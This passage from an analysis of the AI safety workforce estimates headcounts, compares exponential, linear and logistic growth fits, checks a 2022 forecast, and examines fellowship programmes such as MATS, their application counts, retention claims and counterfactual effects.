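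The figures are one person's estimates from public sources, which are incomplete here because many civil servants have no staff page or list only a department. Annual reports, organisation charts, answers to parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests should give better numbers. Anyone making those requests should ask for separate counts of contractors and staff on loan, because a researcher on loan from a university might otherwise be counted twice. People in the Chinese association might also be counted twice if they hold posts at other institutes.

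The table does not include officials in ordinary ministries. A diplomat who spends two days a week negotiating on AI does governance work, but no list of AI institutes includes her. Counting such officials requires asking each ministry which posts cover AI and what share of each post is spent on it.

### Broad estimates of the whole field

Hilton's estimate for 2022 combined three methods, each with a 90% range.

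| Method | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Crediting a share of academic work | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's organisation list | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and one large value raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The two means add up to 419, which Hilton rounded to 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. The academic method has the widest range by far. Hilton estimated that there were around 800 more people in support roles, but the range of 2 to 2,357 makes that figure very uncertain. In December 2022 he had raised his total from 300 to 400, noting that the increase came from a better estimate rather than a sudden influx of researchers.

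Benjamin Todd also raised his estimate of technical researchers, from about 100 (ten groups of ten) in a 2022 Twitter thread to 300, which he said was more likely to be too high than too low. His *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, based on more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. He gave no total, but said that part of the increase came from existing organisations moving effort from other problems. Such moves add experienced people quickly, but they can't sustain a growth rate for long because the supply of willing organisations is limited.

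*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for 80,000 Hours, gives the current broad estimate of "a few thousand people". It argues that McAleese's 1,100 is probably too low because he included only organisations that call their work AI safety, but it does not show how it reached the higher number. For scale, it notes that Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the rise from Hilton's 400 would be nearly 90% a year, much of it due to the broader definition.

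Evidence from companies and conferences provides a check on the estimate of "a few thousand". McAleese's published rows add up to 1,093. Replacing his 105 company staff with Glass.ai's 373 gives 1,361, and adding about 1,000 for conference authors outside known safety organisations gives roughly 2,400. The high total instead uses all of ETO's articles, which average 9,300 a year. Assuming the same five authors per paper and four papers per person each year, that comes to about 11,700 FTEs.

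| Total | FTEs | Groups included |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1,100 | Staff of listed safety organisations, named university groups, teams at four AI companies and the five government-linked bodies |
| Middle | about 2,400 | The low list with Glass.ai's company figure, plus authors of conference safety papers with no known safety organisation or funder |
| High | about 13,000 | The low list with Glass.ai's company figure, plus authors of all ETO safety articles, including those on fairness, bias and explainability |

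With the other assumptions about authorship, the middle total ranges from 1,900 to 3,000. It fits the estimate from 80,000 Hours, although it omits most ministries and all academics who publish only in journals, and may count some company authors twice. The high total is useful mainly as a ceiling, since many of ETO's authors work on problems such as unfair lending decisions rather than on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The three rows use data from different years, so none is an exact count for 2026.

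### Growth in the wider AI workforce

A commenter on McAleese's 2025 analysis guessed that the research force building more capable AI was growing by "more like 30-40% per year", compared with the 21% a year that McAleese had fitted for technical safety. The commenter based this on a few figures quoted from elsewhere. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and the number of machine learning papers was doubling roughly every two years.

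Growth from 300 to 3,000 over four years is 78% a year, and tripling over the same period is 32% a year. Papers that double every two years grow by 41% a year. The guess is therefore close to the last two rates and far below OpenAI's headcount growth, which includes sales staff.

In the conference data, safety papers increased just over 100-fold between 2019 and 2026, while their share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold. The total number of accepted papers must therefore have grown about fourfold, or 22% a year. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences did not grow simply by becoming much less selective. ETO's data suggest that AI research grew faster than 22% a year. Safety made up about 2% of all AI research in both editions while safety output grew 33% a year, so the rest of AI research must have grown about as fast. The 2% is rounded, however, so the share could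 have changed moderately in either direction.

These two sources disagree on whether safety's share of AI research is growing. Almost nothing met the narrow conference definition in 2019, so its share could rise quickly, while ETO's definition includes subjects that were already well established. The ninth edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* describes governance frameworks and evaluation methods as struggling to keep pace with the technology, but that is a judgement about results and could be true whether headcounts rise or fall.

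Ratios of safety researchers to other AI researchers have the same problem. Todd's 2022 thread compared his figure of 100 technical safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, or one in a thousand. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. At the four companies Glass.ai examined, the ratio is about one in thirty, but the denominator includes salespeople and office staff. The simplest way to measure relative growth would be for Glass.ai to repeat its count in March 2027 with the same companies, search terms and treatment of generic titles, and to report research staff separately. Its undercount would then matter less, provided it missed about the same share of people both times.

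## Deciding whether growth is exponential, linear or levelling off

Forecasting from yearly totals requires fitting a curve to them, and different curves can give very different forecasts from the same data. Analysts of a growing field mostly choose between three curves. In the formulas, N₀ is the number of people at the start and t is the number of years since then.

| Model | Formula | What happens each year | 2026 | 2030 |
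|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | N(t) = N₀(1 + g)^t | The field grows by the same percentage | 731 | 1,567 |
| Linear | N(t) = N₀ + at | The field gains the same number of people | 642 | 794 |
| Logistic | N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | Growth speeds up, then slows as the field nears a ceiling L | 695 | 919 |

The forecasts start from 604, McAleese's corrected count of technical FTEs for 2025. The exponential row uses his growth rate of 21%. The linear row adds 38 people a year, the slope of a straight line through his yearly totals. The logistic row uses a ceiling of 1,000 and k = 0.4, one of many pairs that fit those totals about equally well. Here k is the growth rate while the field is tiny, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the field reaches half its ceiling and gains the most people per year.

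For 2026 the forecasts differ by at most 89 people, or 15% of the present count, and miscounting could easily hide a gap of that size. By 2030 the exponential forecast is about twice the linear one.

### Comparing the curves

The quickest test is to plot the totals on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives

ln N(t) = ln N₀ + t ln(1 + g)

which is a straight line with slope ln(1 + g). Linear and logistic growth both bend downwards on such a plot. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, used the same transformation on scientific publications going back to 1670 and found growth of 4.1% a year, a doubling every 17.3 years.

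Assuming each group has had its present headcount since the year it opened, McAleese's corrected technical list gives totals of 50, 51, 51, 51, 56, 56, 108, 110, 134, 134, 154, 264, 386, 522, 605 and 604 for the years 2010 to 2025. These totals don't form a straight line on a logarithmic plot, as they would if growth were exponential. Growth averaged 2% a year from 2010 to 2015, 22% from 2015 to 2020, 50% from 2020 to 2023 and 8% from 2023 to 2025.

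The residuals, the gaps between the observed totals and the fitted curve, are a finer test. If a curve has the right shape, they scatter above and below it in no particular order. With McAleese's 21% curve, the residuals come in runs, with totals below the curve in eight of the nine years from 2013 to 2021 and above it in every year since. The total was 30% under the curve in 2020 and 34% over it in 2023. A straight line fits worse. It starts at minus 76 people in 2010, and its typical miss (the square root of the average squared residual) is 93 FTEs, against 56 for the 21% curve.

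Both tests check a curve against data used to fit it. A stricter test is to leave out some years, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts those years. An exponential curve fitted only to 2010–2022 grows by 18% a year and predicts 434 FTEs for 2025. A straight line fitted to the same years predicts 319. The actual figure of 604 is far above both, though the exponential curve comes closer.

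Flexible curves nearly always fit better, so a comparison has to penalise extra parameters. Bornmann and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for fits like these is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

where S is the sum of the squared residuals, n the number of data points and p the number of fitted parameters. The lowest score wins. For all scientific publications the exponential model scored 2,019 and the logistic 2,206, and the paper rejected logistic growth. In the physical and technical sciences, however, the logistic scored slightly better, at 3,331 against 3,346. Models that split history into four or five periods with different growth rates beat both by a wide margin.

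A straight line fits the technical AI safety totals worse than an exponential or logistic curve, scoring about 151 where the other two both score about 125 (lower is better). The totals are therefore good evidence against linear growth since 2010, but they aren't enough to tell whether growth is exponential or logistic.

### The published fits

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that an exponential model fitted the technical data best, with growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% in FTEs. A linear regression on the logarithms of the corrected totals reproduces both rates, so McAleese probably used that method or a similar one. Fitting the exponential curve to the FTE totals themselves, instead of their logarithms, gives growth of about 25% a year, because the large recent totals then have the most influence on the fit. It also reduces the typical error from 56 FTEs to 41.

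For non-technical work, McAleese saw growth accelerate around 2023 but judged that a straight line fitted the period from 2010 to 2025 well. The LessWrong version adds that the linear models "describe an approximately 30% annual growth rate". Linear growth can't have a constant percentage rate, because it adds the same number of people each year to a growing base. The line through the published non-technical rows adds 33 FTEs a year, so its growth rate was about 30% only briefly, around 2016. On that line, the field grew by 35% between 2015 and 2016, from 96 to 129 FTEs, but would grow by only 8% between 2025 and 2026, from 428 to 461.

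The 30% figure may have been calculated from only the first and last years. The non-technical table lists 10 FTEs in 2010, all at DeepMind, and 489 in 2025, which works out to compound growth of 29.6% a year. That rate depends heavily on the 10 governance staff credited to DeepMind in its first year. If DeepMind had three, the rate would be 40%.

An exponential curve may describe the non-technical totals better than a straight line. A curve growing by about 21% a year misses them by 28 FTEs on average, against 44 for the line. The line's residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, the usual pattern when growth is speeding up. Extended to 2026, the line adds 33 people and the exponential about 100.

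### Why the rates conflict

The average annual growth rate between two counts, N₁ and N₂, taken T years apart is (N₂/N₁)^(1/T) − 1. McAleese's rounded totals of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 give 40% a year. His technical counts for the same years, 300 and 620, give 27%. Both are higher than his fitted rate of 21%.

The 40% growth rate is higher than the 27% technical rate because it includes the non-technical workforce, which grew from 100 to 489 and accounts for more than half of the total increase. The technical rate is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from 21% to 45% because of differences between the 2022 and 2025 lists.

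The 21% covers a much longer period, averaging the slow 2010s with the rapid growth since 2020, in a series that exaggerates the early years. From 2020 to 2025, the same series grows by 31% a year. Authors who quote a growth rate should therefore give the years it covers, and readers should check that recent growth resembles a 15-year average before using that average to predict next year.

*AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications to MATS from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while "deployed research talent" grew only 1.25-fold. The last figure, 25% a year, is the one to compare with McAleese's, because applications measure interest in joining, which can grow much faster than the field. However, the post does not explain how the 25% was calculated. It also discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight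 years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. Growth of 25% a year would make the field only six times larger in that time.

### The 2022 forecast

McAleese's 2022 model is a rare case of a published forecast that can be checked. It projected that the number of technical researchers would grow by 28% a year, reaching 484 in 2025 and about 1,000 in 2028. McAleese's actual count for 2025 was 620, which he corrected to 604, so the forecast was about 20% too low.

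Most of the error came from the curve starting too low. Working back from 484 at 28% a year gives about 230 researchers in 2022, but McAleese's own count for that year was 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have given 581 in 2025, only 4% below the corrected count.

The 2025 list also includes 143 FTEs at groups that were open in 2022 but missing from the earlier list. Without them, the 2025 total is 461 and the forecast of 484 is 5% too high. The forecast was reasonable for the kind of organisation McAleese knew about in 2022, but comparing it with the 2025 figures can't show whether growth was faster or slower than 28%.

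His forecast for organisations was further off. He expected the number of technical groups to double from 20 to 40 by 2029, but the corrected 2025 list already has 66 active groups. Going by the founding dates in that list, 39 groups already existed in 2022, so much of this error also comes from groups he had overlooked.

In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese applied the 28% rate to the whole field. At that rate, the field would have grown from 400 people to about 840 by 2025, 24% below the 1,104 he counted for that year. The estimate is too low because non-technical work grew much faster than 28% a year.

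From 604 in 2025, the original forecast of 1,000 technical researchers in 2028 now requires growth of 18% a year.

### Whether 2025 shows levelling off

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the 2025 data point made McAleese's curves look more like S-curves than exponentials. McAleese replied that the curves flattened because it was only September, so organisations founded later in the year were not yet in the data.

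The incomplete year explains only about 8 of the 128 FTEs by which the 2025 total fell short of 21% growth. His corrected list has five technical groups founded in 2025, with 24 FTEs between them. At that pace, new groups would have added about 32 FTEs in a full year. Three groups with 25 FTEs had closed, so the total would have reached about 612, up 1% from 605 in 2024. Growth of 21% would have required 732.

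A better explanation is that the series counts all of a group's staff from the year the group was founded. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic in 2025 is added to the total for 2021, when Anthropic was founded. Groups founded in 2025 have had little time to hire and average about 5 FTEs, while those founded in 2023 average 14. New groups are also harder to find. A list made this way will show a slowdown in its last year or two even if the field is growing steadily.

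The flattening is therefore weak evidence either way. It would be stronger evidence of a slowdown if a 2027 recount, with two more years to find new groups, still found only a few dozen FTEs at groups founded in 2025, and if archived staff pages showed that hiring at older groups had also slowed.

Fitting an S-curve does not settle the question either. Logistic growth follows

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/L)

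While N is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, and the equation is almost the same as the one for exponential growth. Suppose a field of 604 people is growing at 21% a year. With no ceiling, it has 731 people a year later. With the same k and a ceiling of 10,000, it has 722. No headcount in the field is accurate enough to detect a difference of nine people.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-shaped curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Even unlimited, perfect data from before that point could not show how high the ceiling is. Where early data do contain some information about the ceiling, small errors can obscure it. Similarly, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that estimates of a standard logistic model's growth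 rate and ceiling were relatively poor when the data covered only the early and middle stages.

The technical totals are a good example. Each curve in the table below is fitted to the same 16 years.

| Curve | Typical miss (FTEs) | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 38 people a year | 93 | 530 | 682 |
| Exponential, 21% a year | 56 | 690 | 1,483 |
| Exponential, 25% a year | 41 | 846 | 2,040 |
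| Logistic, ceiling 700, midpoint in 2021 | 44 | 633 | 690 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,500, midpoint in 2025 | 42 | 787 | 1,208 |

(These forecasts follow the fitted curves and do not start from 604, which is why the straight line predicts fewer people for 2026 than McAleese counted in 2025.)

The last three curves fit about equally well, but their forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of three. The curve with the lower ceiling implies that the field had nearly stopped growing by 2025, while the one with the higher ceiling implies that it had only just reached its fastest growth. Publishing either curve alone, with its good fit, would give readers false confidence.

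Sandberg and colleagues also found that S-curves fitted before the midpoint tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating such a ceiling as a lower limit when growth slows gradually. A curve fitted now would often put the ceiling near 1,200 technical FTEs, but the real ceiling could be much higher. They cite world oil production, which has kept rising even though forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak since the 1950s.

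ASBMB's *Millions of new scientific discoveries every year* recounts how Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science, warned in 1963 that research would run out of resources and talent and level off. Many scholars accepted his forecast, but the growth of research has since contradicted it.

The growth of research communities sometimes slows. *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007) found that growth in attendance at the Society for Neuroscience's meetings had slowed from its earlier exponential rate. The possible causes it listed include saturated funding, a shift of talent to fields such as information technology, and the number of hotel rooms in the host cities. A shortage of hotel rooms would limit attendance without limiting neuroscience, so a count can level off because of how people are counted.

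The best guide to a ceiling on the AI safety workforce is evidence on what limits hiring, such as budgets or a shortage of experienced mentors, rather than the curve itself. If a known budget could pay for at most 1,500 technical researchers, an analyst could fix the ceiling, L, at 1,500 and estimate only the growth rate and midpoint.

### What one more year adds

A researcher-year total sums the work of every year so far. Under steady exponential growth, everything in the field was smaller by a factor of 1 + g a year earlier, including that running total. The latest year's share of all the work is therefore

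1 − 1/(1 + g) = g/(1 + g)

At 21% annual growth, the latest year accounts for 0.21/1.21, or 17%, of the running total, and at 40% it accounts for 29%. If the yearly figure grows linearly from zero, the running total rises with the square of the number of years, so after 15 years the latest year accounts for (15² − 14²)/15² = 29/225, or 13%.

The next year adds more work than the last one did. Under exponential growth of 21% a year, it adds 21% to all the work done so far, and at 40% a year it adds 40%. Under linear growth from zero, the sixteenth year adds 31/225, or 14%, to the work of the first fifteen.

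The same arithmetic explains Price's remark in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. Wang and Barabási (2021) repeat it in *Big Science* and give a 12-year doubling time for the scientific literature. At that rate, 80% of everything ever published appeared in the last 28 years, compared with the last eight and a half years in a field growing by 21% a year.

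McAleese's list allows a rough estimate of how much technical AI safety research since 2010 was done in 2025. If each group has always had its present staff, the field supplied about 3,300 researcher-years between 2010 and 2025, 18% of them in 2025. If each group grew linearly from one person, the total is about 1,900, with 32% in 2025. The second assumption is probably more accurate for the 2010s.

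If the workforce does not grow in 2026, its 604 people will add between 18% and 32% to all the technical work done since 2010, depending on which of the two histories is used. If it grows by 21%, to 731 people, they will add between 22% and 39%.

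## Following people through the training programmes

Training programmes have exact records of who took part, so their figures on people entering the field look firmer than a headcount estimated from staff pages. But it is hard to estimate the field's growth from these figures, because one person can attend several programmes, some participants leave for other work, and some were already in the field when they enrolled.

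### From introductory course to job

A newcomer can start with a part-time introductory course, such as those run by the non-profit BlueDot Impact. People aiming at technical research can then take a skills course such as ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering, or join SPAR, where they work on a research project remotely and part-time, without a stipend. The next steps are a full-time fellowship and then a job.

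*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes into a grid by how ready an applicant should be. Its most advanced group for technical research contains MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and Constellation's Astra. The author filled in the grid with help from Claude and accepts that readers may dispute individual placements. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs a fellowship for governance researchers, and ERA and Pivotal run smaller research fellowships.

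Few people seem to go through every stage of training. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had been through nine late-stage fellowships, meaning those that could lead straight to a job. Only 12.4% had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand. The true share is probably higher, since Clay thought people were much less likely to list junior programmes on their profiles.

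The table shows how many people the main programmes take. ARENA's figure comes from *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters 2026), a professional evaluator's audit of 17 programmes. The GovAI and ERA figures are Clay's counts of profiles, which are minimums.

| Programme | Form | Intake |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Part-time introductory courses | 342 people on its 2022 alignment course |
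| ARENA | Skills course | About 30 a cohort |
| SPAR | Part-time remote research projects | About 300 in one round in 2025 |
| GovAI | Governance fellowship | At least 118 fellows to date |
| ERA | Research fellowship | At least 84 fellows to date |
| Pivotal | Nine-week fellowship in London | 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025; about 25 in the summer 2026 cohort; about 3% of applicants accepted |
| MATS | Fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, first run in winter 2021–22 | About 120 in the summer 2026 cohort; 5.7% of applicants accepted |
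| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | Two start dates in 2026, May and July |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Pilot of nearly five months | One intake, September 2026 |

Many more programmes exist. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy alone and guessed that a few hundred people finish them each year. She also reported that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many fellowships still took fewer people than they had room for, so the number of places does not always limit how many people they take.

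### MATS cohort by cohort

MATS publishes more about itself than most programmes do, so its growth is the easiest to follow.

| Cohort | Fellows | Alumni to date | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | | | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | about 157 | |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | | |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 446 | 4.3% |
| Winter 2026 | about 80 | 527 | |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | | 5.7% |

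The summer 2023 figure comes from Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), the next from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, and the 2025 figure from MATS's *Summer 2025*. The figure of 157 is based on a survey in which 72 people made up 46% of the alumni of the first four cohorts. The winter 2026 figure is the 527 alumni MATS reported in May 2026 minus the 446 fellows it reported when advertising its summer 2026 programme. Such totals are slightly inconsistent, as MATS had already claimed "450+" in autumn 2025.

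Summer cohorts grew from 60 to about 120 between 2023 and 2026, or 26% a year. That is close to the 21% a year that McAleese fitted to technical researchers over 15 years and to the 25% that *AI safety undervalues founders* gave for deployed research talent. The number of mentors grew much faster, from 15 to about 100.

In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three. Its first autumn cohort began on 28 September and runs until 4 December. If that cohort is as large as the summer one, about 320 people will have gone through the main programme in 2026. Adding a third cohort is a one-time change that raises yearly capacity by half if cohort sizes stay the same. A comparison of 2025 with 2027 would therefore show rapid growth because of the extra cohort, and the growth rate would drop from 2028 even if each cohort kept growing as before.

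### What applications measure

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first cohort with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Applications per place therefore rose from 3 to 23, nearly doubling each year, but applications measure interest in joining the field rather than its size.

The number of places a programme offers depends on its budget, its mentors and its standards. Suppose a fellowship has 100 places and receives 1,000 applications one year and 2,000 the next. Its acceptance rate falls from 10% to 5%, but it still adds at most 100 people to the field each year.

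Application counts also overstate the number of people who are interested, because one person can apply to many programmes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes one applicant's season of applying to several fellowships. The MATS application alone took 22 hours, but most fellowships ask similar questions, so much of the text could be reused. If 5,000 people apply to two programmes each, the programmes receive 10,000 applications. If the same 5,000 people apply to four each the following year, the total doubles to 20,000 although the number of applicants has not changed.

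The same double counting happens within one programme. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports the summer 2026 applications by research track, and applicants could choose more than one. The five tracks add up to 3,465 applications, 57% more than the 2,203 people who applied.

People also apply repeatedly. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again and says it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times. Pivotal shortened its application form in 2026 and offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a successful applicant. Both changes should increase applications even if interest in the subject does not grow.

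Acceptance rates also depend on the denominator. The 4.3% rate for summer 2025 counts everyone who submitted the first form, and the rate among those who completed every stage is about 7%. In summer 2026, the numbers at each stage were as follows.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the stage where mentors review applications | 804 | 36% |
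| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS could truthfully report an acceptance rate of 6%, or 16% if it counted only people who reached the mentors. Comparisons between programmes or years therefore need to count applicants from the same stage each time.

These figures also give reason to doubt that applications will keep growing. MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025 and an acceptance rate of 4.3%, which implies about 2,300 applicants, slightly more than in summer 2026. If applications had grown 1.8-fold in a year, the rate reported in *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS would have received about 4,100 in summer 2026. Applications per round may have stopped growing because more frequent cohorts spread the same people over more rounds, in which case the yearly total would still be rising. Counting the distinct applicants across all rounds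 in each calendar year would show whether the total is rising.

### Where the graduates go

The retention rate is the share of a programme's graduates who work on AI safety afterwards. MATS says in recruitment posts, such as its call for applications in autumn 2025, that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security and that 10% co-founded organisations in the field. Its website now gives 75% for alumni from before 2026.

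These two figures cover different groups. If a third of the pre-2026 alumni finished in 2025, and the earlier ones still had a rate of 80%, the rate for the 2025 graduates would have to be

(0.75 − 0.80 × 2/3) / (1/3) = 65%

Recent graduates may need more time to find a job. Some earlier alumni may also have left the field, which would lower the 80% itself. Publishing the rate for each cohort one year and two years after it finished would distinguish between these explanations.

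The description of the work counted in MATS's retention figures has also changed. Its 2024 survey asked whether people were working on "AI alignment/control" or doing alignment research independently. Later figures refer to safety and security, and the latest to "alignment, transparency, and security". With a broader description, the retention rate can stay steady while the share of graduates doing the original kind of work falls.

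The 2024 survey is the better documented of the two that MATS has described. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% as employees or interns and 29% independently. The other 85 alumni (54%) did not reply, so the retention rate could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of them worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer the top of that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

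A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that it leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The published results are also inconsistent. According to the written summary, between 50% and just over 80% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort. But the table, which covers the 106 respondents MATS could match to a cohort, implies that about 101 of them (95%) worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier AI company. That is possible only if at least 81 people were counted in both groups. The table may be based on miscoded answers, and neither version is a sound basis for a retention rate.

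The timing is also a problem, because 33 of the 106 belonged to the eighth cohort, whose main programme ended in August 2025, around the time of the survey. Roughly three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so many of those 33 were probably still in training.

Clay's dataset covers nine fellowships, including MATS, and he found that about 80% of their alumni were still working in AI safety. He called this result directional rather than conclusive. He had no formal definition of AI safety work, and he extracted the data with AI tools, then judged each person by eye. The dataset omits people who do not list a fellowship on LinkedIn. Its 647 profiles include 218 from MATS, about half of the 446 fellows MATS reported, so the other half may have gone elsewhere. Clay also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the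 safety teams.

Of the same 647 people, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one that put them in the dataset. The share was 6.9% at MATS and 20.2% at ERA, which suggests that ERA serves partly as a step towards other programmes. People in a second fellowship presumably count as still working in AI safety, so a retention rate of 80% could include up to 11 percentage points of people who have not yet found a job.

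Other programmes publish similar claims with less detail.

| Programme | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, a research programme | 90% of alumni went on to AI safety or security work | Statement in recruitment posts |
| Talos, a governance fellowship | 70% of alumni | 58 of 83 people, given in a donation appeal |
| BlueDot Impact, all courses | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months | No definition, number of graduates or method |
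| BlueDot Impact, 2022 alignment course | 36% worked on AI safety nearly full time by early 2024 | 123 of 342 people, from online searches and a survey |
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | Over 40% joined Anthropic full time | Company announcement, in an unofficial copy |

The first three come from Thomas-Walters, who noted that the percentages stated most confidently tended to appear in promotional material, while programmes that published full reports gave lower figures with caveats.

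### The missing comparison group

A retention rate measures how many graduates stay in the field. To find out whether a programme made the field larger, an analyst needs its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose 80% of a cohort of 120, or 96 people, stay in AI safety. If half of those 96 would have joined the field anyway, the programme added 48 people.

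Many fellowship alumni would probably have entered the field anyway. People who apply to an AI safety fellowship already want to work on AI safety, and the programme picks the strongest of them, who have the best chance of finding a job without help. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggested that people this committed are the most likely to have entered the field on their own.

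None of the 17 programmes in her audit had published any comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures. Programmes that discussed the counterfactual asked participants to judge it. In the MATS survey, for example, 78% of alumni thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and participants cannot know what would have happened otherwise.

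BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course shows roughly how much these distinctions matter. Of the 342 participants, 18 worked on AI safety when the course began and 123 did by early 2024, an increase of 105. Eighty-five of those 105 had already wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot thought that most of the other 20 would not have been working on AI safety without the course. On that reasoning, at most 20 new careers, or 6% of participants, are clearly due to the course, though it may have brought many others into the field sooner.

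AI Safety Camp, which dates from 2018, places newcomers in mentored project teams. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field, a share similar to the previous programme's. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and one of its authors is a former participant. Even so, two organisations that tried to separate new entrants from people who would have joined the field anyway estimated that new entrants made up a tenth of participants or fewer. Both programmes are short and take people at an early stage, so the share at a selective full-time fellowship could be quite different.

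Thomas-Walters proposed comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed. Most programmes score their applicants, but the scores are poor at separating candidates of similar quality, so people just above and just below the cutoff should have had similar prospects. The analyst would look up both groups 18 months after the decision and compare how many work full time on AI safety. Most of this information is public, so the comparison needs no new survey, though programmes would need a lawful basis for using old application data.

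Small cohorts limit what one programme could learn from this. Take 60 admitted applicants, 80% of whom work in the field later, and 60 near misses, of whom 60% do. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/60 + 0.6 × 0.4/60) ≈ 8 percentage points

so the 95% range runs from about 4 to 36 points. Pooling five such cohorts narrows it to between 13 and 27. Thomas-Walters favoured pooling across programmes for this reason.

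Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme aims to speed up talented people rather than to supply people who would never have come. Another commenter had suggested a randomised trial, but Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that results would take too long. Neither objection applies to a study of past applicants. If MATS mostly brings people in sooner, a near-miss study could measure that too, by comparing how long each group took to find a first job.

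Helping people join the field sooner affects a headcount differently from recruiting people who would not otherwise have joined. If every member of a cohort of 120 joins one year early, the field has 120 more people for that year and the same number afterwards as it would have had anyway. If the programme does this with a cohort of the same size every year, the field stays 120 people larger than it would have been, but its annual growth is no higher after the first year.

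Someone who helps select participants for ML4Good, which runs training courses, raised another objection. He said that in his experience three people in a class may contribute more than all the others together, and that a near-miss comparison only measures the effect on the weakest people admitted. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found a way into the field without the programme. Her design is well suited to measuring how many people work in the field, because a headcount gives each person the same weight.

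She also raised a problem that no study of applicants can settle. A placement makes the field larger only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. If an organisation has one vacancy and several suitable candidates, a fellowship may change who gets the job without changing the number of researchers.

### Reconciling the flow with the stock

Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80% stayed in AI safety, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join a field that McAleese counted at about 1,100 in September 2025. The field would then have 2,700 to 3,100 people, a rise of roughly 145% to 180% in about a year. McAleese's totals grew by 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Employing all these graduates in new posts would take another 21 to 27 institutes the size of UK AISI, which has 75 staff.

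The estimate of the flow of fellows is uncertain. Żurek made it herself, published no list of the programmes behind it, and had been in the field for four months when she wrote. MATS would supply about 320 fellows, and SPAR would supply 600 if it ran two rounds of 300. Other programmes would have to supply more than 1,300 to reach the estimate's midpoint of 2,250, which would take 35 programmes with Pivotal's 2025 intake. The total is plausible only if it includes many part-time participants or several large programmes.

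The yearly change in the stock depends on several quantities:

ΔN = G × u × s × v + H − X

Here G is the number of people finishing fellowships, u is the share who had not already done one, s is the share who then work on AI safety, and v is the share of those the headcount would include. H is the number who join without a fellowship, and X is the number who leave. The simple calculation multiplies only G by s, which assumes that u and v are 100% and that H and X cancel.

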